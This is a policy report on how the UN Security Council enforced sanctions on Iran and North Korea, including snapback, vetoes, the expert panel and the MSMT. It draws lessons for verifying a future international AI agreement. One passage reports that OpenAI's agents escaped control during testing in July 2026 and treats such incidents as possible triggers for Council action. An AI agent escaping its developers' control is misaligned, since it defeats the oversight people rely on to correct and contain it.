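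The Council voted on 19 September on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and the Republic of Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. The clause still mattered a great deal, because the nine governments that voted against the draft had exactly enough votes to pass a new sanctions resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

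Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for diplomacy. They pointed out that Iran and the IAEA had signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September to resume cooperation. France answered that Iran had refused to take concrete steps, including on the whereabouts of its highly enriched uranium. Slovenia and Sierra Leone objected that the extension set no firm conditions. The draft failed on 26 September by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The thirty days ran out the next day.

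### The dispute over whether snapback happened

After the second vote, the Russian representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran make three main legal arguments for this position.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued in July 2025 that the E3 had lost the right to give notice under the snapback clause. He wrote that they had forfeited their status as participants by breaking their own commitments, since they had failed to deliver the economic benefits promised to Iran after the American withdrawal and had kept some national sanctions. The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notice from a participant. This reply is fairly convincing. Unlike the United States, which announced its departure in 2018, the Europeans never left the deal, and nothing in the resolution lets another party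 expel them for poor performance.

The objection about the dispute procedure is better. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argues that the notice violated that procedure, which is set out in the deal, and Russia agrees that the E3 had not exhausted it. The E3 had started the procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and paragraph 11 does not make them a condition for giving notice. But under the deal, the notifying state is supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. The E3 have the stronger argument on the text of the resolution, which is binding, though Russia's complaint is reasonable under the deal that the resolution endorsed.

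The third argument is that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the sanctions. This largely depends on the other two arguments, because under paragraph 9 the resolution does not expire if the earlier sanctions have returned. In a later letter, the E3 (2025) said that the procedure had been "followed to the letter" and that denying the result contradicted Article 25 of the Charter, which requires members to carry out the Council's decisions. France has also told the Council that the Secretary-General acknowledged the return of the sanctions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

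Iran has not changed its position. In a letter of 2 December 2026, it objected that the Secretary-General had no mandate to keep reporting on resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. The resolution does not designate a court or official to settle the dispute.

### Sanctions without a working committee

The European Union and the United Kingdom reinstated their sanctions within days of the deadline, and the United States had kept its own in place since 2018. Russia and China say that the restored measures do not bind them. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, quotes an American ambassador as saying that Russia violated resolution 1929 by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The accusation comes from an interested party, but such a delivery would be consistent with Russia's legal position.

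Other states fall in between, and the Council has few ways to find out where. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) found that the sanctions committee created by resolution 1737 held no meetings from late September 2025 to 10 March 2026. The committee did receive nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and it allowed them all. Those requests are modest evidence that some governments treat the freeze as law, since a government that thought it had lapsed would have no reason to ask. Russia and China responded to each request by stating that they do not recognise the committee.

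Russia and China stopped the sanctions committee's work without a veto. The committee decides by consensus, so their objection blocked its report to the Council. It also has no chair, because Council members could not agree on how to distribute the chairs of their subsidiary bodies for 2026. By August, the dispute had delayed the appointments for all these bodies by eight months, which *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) calls a record. The other Council members could still hold meetings on Iran over Russian and Chinese objections, as they did in March.

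The committee has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*), but the panel of experts did, and its mandate expired on 26 September 2026 after the Russian and Chinese vetoes. By then the panel had gone a year without members. The British ambassador, MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that it "will no longer operate" (*Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). The United States began seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions instead (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

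### A second referral and almost no inspections

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, for their safety. Iran later let them visit some sites that had not been attacked, but then stopped the visits. A new war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, counts 22 nuclear sites and one associated facility, and says that Iran still admits inspectors to the Bushehr power plant because Russia insists on it. If so, Russia, which has done the most to block the Council's sanctions, has also preserved the IAEA's access to the only site where it can still work.

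On 9 September 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Council again, almost fifteen months after its finding of June 2025. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) names Russia, China and Niger as the three opponents. Russia and China had no veto on the Board, so they could not stop the referral, but the Council took no new measures against Iran in response. At a meeting the next day, Russia's ambassador said Russia would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

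News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told the Council on 27 October that Iran was still refusing access everywhere except Bushehr. The agency has been unable to verify about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent since the attacks of June 2025. In its report of 13 November, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and it urged "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said that inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

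Snapback is not to blame for most of this, because Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks, two months before the European notice. But restoring sanctions has not brought the inspectors back, and with the war continuing it is hard to tell how much pressure the sanctions add.

### What an AI agreement could copy

An AI agreement could reverse the vote in the same way. When states conclude the agreement, the Council would adopt a resolution that lists sanctions for a serious breach, including, for example, a ban on chip sales, and suspends them from the start. If a party gave notice of a breach, the sanctions would take effect after a fixed period unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The Council could also determine in the same resolution that a serious breach would threaten the peace, so that it would not have to argue over Article 39 during a crisis.

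All five permanent members would have to vote for that resolution or abstain. They did so in 2015, when the target was Iran and the sanctions already existed. For AI, they would have to agree on new sanctions before anyone had broken the rules, and the United States and China would have to accept that the sanctions might one day apply to them. Either could bring sanctions back on the other by vetoing any attempt to keep them suspended, and the accused government could not veto their return. That symmetry might make the bargain acceptable, but it also gives each government a reason to refuse, because the other could start the process on weak evidence. The two are more likely to agree on a clause that covers only other states, for example a country that lets companies train prohibited models in its data centres. Such a clause would stop permanent members from using their vetoes to shield those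 states, but it would not cover the two leading AI states.

The drafters of an AI agreement could fix several faults that the Iranian case exposed. They could require a finding by the AI agency before a party gives notice. This would make abuse harder, but a board that acted as slowly as the IAEA's could then delay the process for years. The agreement should state when a party loses the right to give notice, whether it must first complete a dispute procedure, and who certifies that the sanctions have returned. The panel of experts' mandate should last as long as the sanctions, and the sanctions committee should be able to appoint a chair and report without consensus.

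Even a well-drafted clause would only restore a legal duty, and Russia and China have shown that permanent members can deny the duty exists and keep trading. A ban on advanced chips would depend most on the few governments whose companies make the chips and the equipment to produce them. If one of those governments rejected the notice, the accused state might still get its chips even if the sanctions returned on schedule.

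## North Korea: two referrals and the sanctions that followed, 1993 to 2022

The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and 2003. The first referral led to a resolution without sanctions, and the second led to no resolution. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. For most of this period, China did not need to cast a veto to shield North Korea, because the other members knew that it might.

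### 1993: a refused inspection

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA entered into force only in April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples and found that they were inconsistent with the declaration. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told Council members in a briefing published by the agency (IAEA 1993) that the plutonium and the nuclear waste were "like two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. Blix could not say whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

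The agency looked for the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium because separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed that a building at the Yongbyon nuclear centre had a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At a second site, the North Koreans had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it. In February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond the places a state has declared. North Korea replied that both sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

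On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, only 51 days after the request for a special inspection. *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993) reports that China and Libya voted against, while India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. Blix told the Council that the safeguards system needs its backing when a state resists such an inspection.

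On 11 May the Council adopted resolution 825 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors, and said the Council would consider further action if necessary, but did not mention sanctions. *North Korea rejects N-treaty demand by UN* (Whitaker, 1993) reported that the sponsors had worded the text carefully to avoid a Chinese veto. China did not want to corner North Korea, and it feared that sanctions could set a precedent for action against China itself. Any embargo would have failed without Chinese cooperation. South Korea also opposed sanctions, although it welcomed the vote as a sign that the North could no longer rely on China.

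North Korea rejected the resolution, but in June it suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. China's preference for talks in 1993 looks fairly reasonable, since the talks stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, although they did not get the inspectors into the two waste sites.

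### 2003: withdrawal and silence

The arrangement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December, North Korea expelled the inspectors, cut the agency's seals and blocked its cameras. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which requires three months' notice to the Security Council so that the Council can deal with any threat to the peace. North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of this notice in 1993.

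On 12 February 2003, the Board declared North Korea in "further non-compliance" and referred it to the Council again (IAEA, 2003). *North Korea Nuclear Issue Sent to U.N. Security Council* (Aita, 2003) reports that 31 members voted in favour and none against, with Russia and Cuba abstaining and two members absent. China had stopped opposing a referral, but Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, said that everyone on the Board thought it was too early for enforcement, and that the Council should serve as a focal point for diplomacy. He also warned that North Korea's "chronic noncompliance" since 1993 set a dangerous precedent.

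The Council did not discuss the case until 9 April, a day before the withdrawal would take effect if the three months were counted from January. China's Foreign Ministry had already called the Council's involvement "not appropriate", according to VOA's *China, Russia to Oppose Any UN Statement on N. Korea* (2003). The United States had spent weeks seeking a statement that condemned the withdrawal. Behind closed doors, the Chinese ambassador said twice that he wanted the Council only to express concern, and Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, supported him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Balks at U.S. Bid to Condemn N. Korea* (2003). A formal Council statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so China could block this one without using its veto. The members conveyed their concern and planned no more talks on the subject that month, according to RFE/RL (2003).

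China's stated reason was that a reprimand would complicate diplomacy, and North Korea had threatened to treat sanctions as an act of war. Other countries also contributed to the delay. South Korea quietly lobbied Council members against a tough statement, and the United States, which had just invaded Iraq, also said it wanted a diplomatic solution. China did put some pressure on North Korea. It reportedly cut off an oil pipeline to the country for three days in March, and from August it hosted the six-party talks with the two Koreas, Japan, Russia and the United States.

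The talks produced a joint statement in September 2005, but by then North Korea had declared that it had nuclear weapons. *NPT Withdrawal*, an article published more than two years after North Korea announced its withdrawal, complained that the Council "did nothing" about the first state to leave the treaty.

### 2006: a veto threat, then a nuclear test

North Korea fired a series of missiles on 4 and 5 July 2006. Japan proposed a Chapter VII resolution that would ban missile-related trade, and thirteen of the fifteen members were ready to accept it, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No.3*. China and Russia circulated a softer text that asked states to "exercise vigilance" and urged, but did not require, North Korea to stop its launches. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, argued that the launches had broken no treaty. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, feared that others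 would use Chapter VII as a basis for military action. He told reporters that if Japan's draft came to a vote unchanged, "the instructions to me is to veto it" (Los Angeles Times, *A Softer Option to Sway N. Korea*).

The sponsors removed the reference to Chapter VII, and the Council adopted resolution 1695 unanimously on 15 July, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts compromise resolution putting sanctions on North Korea* (2006). Few hidden vetoes are as well documented. The resolution still condemned North Korea and demanded that it suspend its missile programme, but the veto threat had removed the sponsors' explicit basis for binding sanctions.

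Less than three months later, China voted for Chapter VII sanctions. In early October, North Korea said that it would test a nuclear device. The Council urged it not to, but North Korea carried out the test on 9 October. The British ambassador said that if the Council could not use Chapter VII after a nuclear test, one had to wonder whether it would ever use it again. The Council unanimously adopted the sanctions in resolution 1718 on 14 October.

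China and Russia still got much of the draft changed. A Chinese envoy told President George W. Bush that China would accept strong measures, but only against weapons of mass destruction. The United States then added a provision ruling out military action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nears Action on N. Korea* (2006). The United States also replaced a blanket arms embargo with a ban on heavy weapons, according to Reuters' *UN Council gets new compromise text on N Korea* (2006), and described cargo inspections as "cooperative". The final resolution cited Article 41, as the later sanctions resolutions on Iran did.

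China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said right after voting for the 2006 sanctions resolution that China did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo (UN, 2006). Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that sanctions should not go on indefinitely and that the Council should lift them once North Korea complied. North Korea's ambassador called the Council "gangster-like" and rejected the resolution.

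### More tests and more sanctions, 2009 to 2017

The Council answered each of North Korea's six nuclear tests with new sanctions, and all six votes were unanimous.

| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days between | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes and travel bans |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 | Ban on almost all North Korean arms exports; a panel of experts |
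| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 | Restrictions on banking and bulk cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | Annual cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | Cap on refined oil imports; ban on textile exports |

The Council also imposed sanctions after long-range missile launches, including in August and December 2017. China and Russia had several reasons to vote in favour. Each test defied their public appeals and damaged a non-proliferation system in which both hold privileged positions. Both governments also presented sanctions as a way to bring North Korea back to talks, and they could limit the measures by negotiating over the text. According to *Trump Administration Pulls Back from Aggressive U.N. Resolution on North Korea*, from the European think tank ECFR, the United States faced a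 double veto in September 2017 and dropped its proposals to impose a total oil embargo and to let its warships board vessels by force. The remaining measures would cut North Korea's refined oil imports by nearly a third.

China's consent mattered for more than its vote, because China was by far North Korea's largest trading partner and would have to enforce many of the measures. But North Korea kept expanding its arsenal as sanctions increased, and by the end of 2017 it had tested what it called a hydrogen bomb and launched missiles of intercontinental range.

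### The double veto of May 2022

In resolution 2397 of December 2017, the Council promised to restrict oil supplies further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched several in 2022, and the United States proposed a resolution to lower the caps on oil. On 26 May, thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it (UN Security Council, 2022). FOX 29's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) described this as the first serious division among the five permanent members on a North Korea sanctions resolution.

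The 2017 promise failed because the Council still had to adopt a new resolution to carry it out. The Council had agreed in advance on the trigger and the type of penalty but, unlike under the snapback clause for Iran, a permanent member could still veto the penalty.

Explaining his vote, China's ambassador said that the resolutions on North Korea were "an integral whole" and that governments should not put "one-sided emphasis" on sanctions (Xinhua, *UN Security Council fails to adopt resolution on DPRK sanctions*, 2022). He also said that sanctions would escalate the confrontation (Zhang, China Daily, 2022). China and Russia called the draft inhumane, according to a UN press release. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, replied that the Council had had "a remarkable record of consensus" on North Korea and that two members had now broken it (UN video services).

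The argument continued on 8 June in the General Assembly, which had recently decided to hold a debate after every veto. China told the Assembly that North Korea had taken steps towards denuclearisation in 2018 and that the United States had not reciprocated. DW's *In landmark UN meeting, China and Russia defend veto* reports that an American diplomat called the two countries' explanations for their vetoes "insufficient, not credible and not convincing", and asked whether they had put their partnership above global security. China answered that its vote was "entirely reasonable and justified".

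China had a point about the sanctions, which had failed to stop the weapons programme in sixteen years, but this does not explain why it voted for more of them in 2017 after the same kind of launch. Relations among the permanent members had probably changed more than the facts about North Korea. The United States and China had become open rivals, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the vote. North Korea had not tested a nuclear device since September 2017, so the double veto does not show what China and Russia would have done after a seventh test.

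### Would an AI breach come with a warning?

North Korea publicly expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty, yet the Council imposed no sanctions for almost four years. The permanent members agreed to them only after North Korea conducted a nuclear test, which it announced and which seismographs in many countries could detect. The test made North Korea much harder to defend, but by then it already had the capability the Council wanted to prevent.

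A prohibited AI training run may produce no such event. It ends with a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and a government could use the model without announcing it. An AI agency would probably have evidence like Blix's in 1993, for example chip records that did not match a data centre's electricity use. That kind of evidence persuaded the IAEA Board, but the Council responded only with a request. Delay could also do more harm than it did with North Korea, which took another eleven years after its first nuclear test to launch an intercontinental missile. A government could copy a finished AI model and put it to work within hours.

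However, AI incidents could prompt the Council to act, as nuclear tests did. A nuclear weapon does not explode by itself during development, but an AI agent can escape control while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Unlike a nuclear test, such an incident could warn the Council before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. The July incident helped bring loss of control before the Council within three months. After a much worse incident, the permanent members might agree as quickly as they did in October 2006.

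That is possible, but a nuclear test showed at once what North Korea had built and that it had defied the Council. An AI incident may show neither a breach nor who was responsible. A company could cause one while obeying every treaty limit, and a careful government could exceed the limits without causing an incident. Repeated incidents could also come to seem normal. AI incidents are therefore more likely to lead governments to write rules than to unite the permanent members against a state that breaks them.

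A refused inspection would be a better trigger, because other states can see it and it may happen early. North Korea turned inspectors away in 1993 and expelled them in 2002, years before its first nuclear test. An AI agreement could make such a refusal grounds for snapback as well as referral.

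## The expert panel on North Korea, the Russian veto of 2024 and the monitoring team that replaced it

From 2009 to 2024, a small panel of experts investigated breaches of the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea and published its findings. Soon after the panel began reporting on suspected arms shipments from North Korea to Russia, Russia ended the panel's work by vetoing a one-year extension of its mandate. Eleven governments then set up a monitoring team, which has published three detailed reports. The team works outside the UN, and neither China nor Russia takes part.

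### The committee and the panel

When the Council imposes sanctions, it normally creates a committee of all fifteen members to oversee them. The committee for North Korea is called the 1718 Committee, after the resolution that set it up in 2006. It keeps the list of people and companies whose assets states must freeze, grants exemptions, and reports to the Council every 90 days. It decides by consensus. The chair usually circulates a proposal in writing, and the proposal passes if no member objects before the deadline. Any member of the committee, including an elected one, can therefore block a proposal, whereas only the five permanent members can do so in the Council.

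The committee has no investigators of its own. In 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council gave it a panel of experts, which had eight members in its later years. The UN Secretary-General appointed them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. 須江秀司 (2024) describes how the panel worked in *解散に至った国連北朝鮮専門家パネル回顧録*, a memoir of his three years as a member. Five of the eight experts came from the Council's permanent members and the others from Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Each had a field: nuclear issues, missiles, other weapons, finance, procurement and trade, regional security, customs, or shipping. Nobody was assigned to cybercrime, so the finance and procurement experts shared it.

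The Council renewed the panel's mandate for one year at a time, normally in late March. The Secretary-General appointed the members, who started on 1 May and wrote two reports a year. A newcomer had about a month to learn the job before the first letters of inquiry went out.

Most of the panel's decisions also required consensus. The experts argued over each draft paragraph by paragraph in video meetings. 須江 recalls that some colleagues traded insults and that some would suddenly leave the call. They also bargained, for instance by giving way on one passage in return for support on a more important one. The Chinese and Russian experts could therefore weaken a finding before any government saw it. But a finding they had accepted was much harder for China or Russia to dismiss as Western propaganda.

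### How the panel built a case

The panel could not search premises or force anyone to answer questions, and resolution 1874, which created it, only urged states to cooperate. Its experts worked from satellite images, company databases, published research and whatever governments chose to share. Some leads came from outside researchers. In March 2021, the British think tank RUSI and an investigative non-profit alleged that Winson, a Singapore oil trader, was central to North Korea's oil smuggling, which Winson denied. GTR's *UN probes links between Singapore oil trader and North Korea sanctions evasion* reports that the panel later alleged further links.

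When the panel suspected a breach, it wrote to the governments, companies or people involved, set out its evidence and asked for an explanation. It gave them four to six weeks, and very few replied in time. 須江 thinks the letters were useful anyway. After receiving letters, one institution cancelled an academic agreement with North Korea and an exporter promised to drop planned shipments.

The panel did not have to prove its findings beyond reasonable doubt, and no court tested them. In 2006, a Council working group had recommended that experts on all such panels rely on authentic documents and their own observation where possible, look for several independent sources otherwise, and let the accused respond.

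The panel's last report, published in March 2024, contains an investigation that shows what these methods could achieve. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an assessment on a website that specialises in North Korea, sets out the evidence:

1. UN member states told the panel that a Russian ship, the Angara, was known for transporting ammunition and had moved hundreds of containers from Rajin in North Korea to the Russian port of Dunay.
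2. The panel traced one delivery to a date and a place. On 12 September 2023, the ship delivered 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility.
3. Further information indicated that the cargo was explosive.
4. Other evidence suggested that trains then took it to a Russian military supply site near the front in Ukraine.

None of this proved directly that the containers held weapons, because the panel had not looked inside one. It could establish the ship, the route and the quantity with some confidence, and infer the contents from where the cargo went. The experts needed an invitation to get physical evidence, and Ukraine gave them one. Panel members then inspected North Korean-made ballistic missiles in Kyiv.

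### Where committee members could block

The panel sent its signed report to the committee about a month before it went to the Council, and the UN published it about a month after that. This gave governments time to object. In August 2018, Russia held up a report that described Russian breaches. After the panel changed the text, the United States objected to the new version. In the 2024 negotiations, China proposed formally requiring the committee's endorsement before a report could go to the Council, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Under the consensus rule, any committee member named in a report could then have kept that report from the Council.

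Members could also accept a report and refuse to act on it. The panel could recommend names for the sanctions list, but only the committee could add them. In January 2022, the United States proposed adding five North Koreans after a series of missile tests, and China and Russia put the proposal on hold.

Oil is the clearest example of a well-supported finding that the Council did not act on. The Council allows North Korea to import 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year. In 2019 the United States and 25 other states sent the panel images, data and calculations to show that North Korea had passed the limit in four months (UN Panel of Experts, 2019). By September 2023, according to the panel's last report, North Korean tankers had made 87 delivery runs that year and had probably brought in two or three times the annual limit. The estimate is rough because a satellite can show a tanker in port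 but not how full it is, though only a very large error would put the true total below the limit. 38 North notes that fifty-five states called for action, but Russia and China blocked it.

### The veto of 28 March 2024

The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on North Korea, circulated a resolution to extend the panel's mandate on 26 February 2024. It produced five versions in less than a month and postponed the vote by six days to keep negotiating. China wanted fewer reports and meetings. Russia went further and demanded a "sunset clause" under which all sanctions on North Korea would expire unless the Council renewed them every year.

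The existing sanctions have no end date. In exchange for one more year of the panel, the other members would have given Russia the power to end all the sanctions twelve months later by vetoing their renewal.

The sponsors offered smaller concessions. Under the final draft, the Council would have declared itself ready to review the sanctions by April 2025, the panel's midterm report would have become confidential, and the committee would have reported every 120 days. Thirteen members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained.

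Russia's representative told the Council that the sanctions had failed to achieve their aims, placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans and no longer fitted the situation on the peninsula. He called the panel a Western "weapon" that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. He also claimed that North Korea was the only country under open-ended sanctions with no provision for changing them, but a clause does let the Council adjust the measures. China's representative referred to that clause in the same debate, and China and Russia had tried to use it in a draft of their own. The statements are in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

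The American representative replied that the Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for fourteen years, and that Russia had turned against the panel because it had begun to report on Russian breaches. South Korea's representative said the veto was "almost comparable to destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The United States, South Korea, France, Japan and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement that day accusing Russia of trying to silence an independent investigation (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024).

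The timing supports the accusation. Russia had accepted every earlier renewal, and it cast the veto three weeks after the panel published its evidence on the Angara. But Russia and China had wanted to ease the sanctions since at least 2021, well before those shipments, and an annual review has precedent, since the Council renews some other sanctions every year, including those on South Sudan. Russia probably wanted both to ease the sanctions and to stop the panel from investigating its own conduct. It used the panel as leverage against the sanctions, and when that failed, its veto still ended the panel. Russia had this leverage because the panel's mandate needed renewal every year, which allows a government that dislikes the sanctions to threaten the panel. Malta's representative rightly said that the Council should keep arguments about the sanctions separate from the experts' mandate.

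The panel closed on 30 April 2024. The sanctions, the list and the committee remained, as did every state's duty to apply the measures. But the committee had lost its independent investigators. It later lost its chair too, in the same dispute over appointments that left the Iran committee without one. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) expected that Denmark, which held the Council's presidency that month, would have to present the committee's report instead.

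### Eleven governments take over

In October 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Like the panel, it was set up to report violations of the UN sanctions. Its authority comes only from its member governments, so neither a Council vote nor a veto by a permanent member outside the group can stop its work.

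The team has published three reports, each on a single subject. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* says the team found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion in a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the October report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations.

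MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, appeared on 16 September 2026. The Council had ordered all states to send North Korean workers home by 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 of them are still abroad in at least 17 countries, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It accuses Russia of disguising workers as students and says some of them build military drones in Tatarstan.

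The team works mainly from its members' information and from open sources, and for the cyber report it also used data from private companies. Before it published the labour report, it notified 35 countries, which gave nearly every government it named a chance to respond, and it printed answers that contained something new. This procedure is fair and similar to the panel's letters. But outsiders cannot check intelligence that the team's members do not release. The figures are also much less exact than they look, since the highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gave only "around 100,000", the top of the range.

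The larger weakness is political, because the team's eleven members are the United States and ten of its close partners, and the accused can dismiss the reports as the work of an opposing bloc. North Korea's foreign ministry called the labour report a distortion and said that no third party had the right to investigate its relations with other countries. North Korea had also rejected the UN sanctions, so it was never likely to accept the new team. Doubts inside the Council matter more. According to Security Council Report, some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body the Council has created, and the team's supporters could respond by adding members to the team and explaining more about how it works.

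The team's members regard it as a substitute for the panel. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, issued with the labour report and published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, they asked the Council to restore the panel with the same strength and structure as before.

### Have the new reports changed anything?

The monitoring team's reports seem to have helped some governments impose sanctions, but there is little sign that they have changed what North Korea does. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, notes that the United States imposed sanctions on North Korean bankers and an IT company in November 2025, soon after the cyber report. After the labour report, the European Union imposed sanctions on three people and four organisations on 12 October 2026. They included the head of a Russian property developer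 that employs North Koreans on building sites in Vladivostok, according to RMF24's *UE przedstawiła kolejne sankcje. Poważne konsekwencje dla Rosji i Korei Północnej*. The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* reports that ten European countries outside the EU, including Serbia and Norway, promised to align their policies with the decision.

At the end of October, the eleven governments and the EU claimed in a joint statement that the month's European, American and Australian sanctions built on the team's reporting (News' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026)). The claim is plausible but hard to test, because the governments that imposed most of these sanctions had also given the team information and might have acted on it without a joint report. The benefit is probably coordination, since a published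 report gives several governments the same account to act on and lets a country like Serbia join in without relying on secret American intelligence.

Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) covers an American government allegation that North Korea stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after the cyber report. About 10,000 new North Korean workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026, and the MSMT expects the number to grow. The UN panel had not stopped the thefts or the oil smuggling either, so these failures do not prove that the new team is worse. Both bodies could expose a breach, but most of the oil, workers and money passed through countries whose governments were unwilling to act.

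### A comparable panel for AI

If a state broke an AI agreement and refused to admit inspectors, and the Council banned others from selling it advanced chips or renting it computing power, a panel with about as many experts as the North Korean one could investigate whether companies obeyed the ban. The experts would need to know how companies make and distribute chips, how customs and shipping records work, how to trace company owners and payments, how cloud providers rent out computing power, how to estimate a data centre's electricity use, and how developers train large models.

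| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records, serial numbers | Who bought the chips and where they were last recorded | Where they went after the last honest record |
| Company registers and bank transfers | Who controls a buyer and who paid | The owner, where a register is secret or a bank refuses to answer |
| Cloud providers' customer and billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | What the customer ran on them, or for whom |
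| Satellite images and electricity data | That a site is running a large amount of equipment | Which chips it contains and what they are doing |

The panel on North Korea dealt with similar shell companies. It traced two tankers, the Sky Venus and the Sunward, to a Taiwanese shipping company through firms in Samoa and the Seychelles that existed to handle payments for the cargoes. The shipping company denied supplying North Korea and said it had sold the oil to a buyer in Hong Kong, according to GTR's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*. A chip dealer could likewise say it had sold to a legitimate customer and knew nothing of what happened next.

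A US smuggling case suggests what an AI panel could prove. In November 2025, the Department of Justice announced charges against four people for exporting Nvidia chips to China without the required US licences. Prosecutors alleged that the group used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never taken part in a property deal, and sent the chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly carried 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China. US officers stopped two more shipments, of newer chips. Prosecutors also traced more than $3.8 million in transfers from China.

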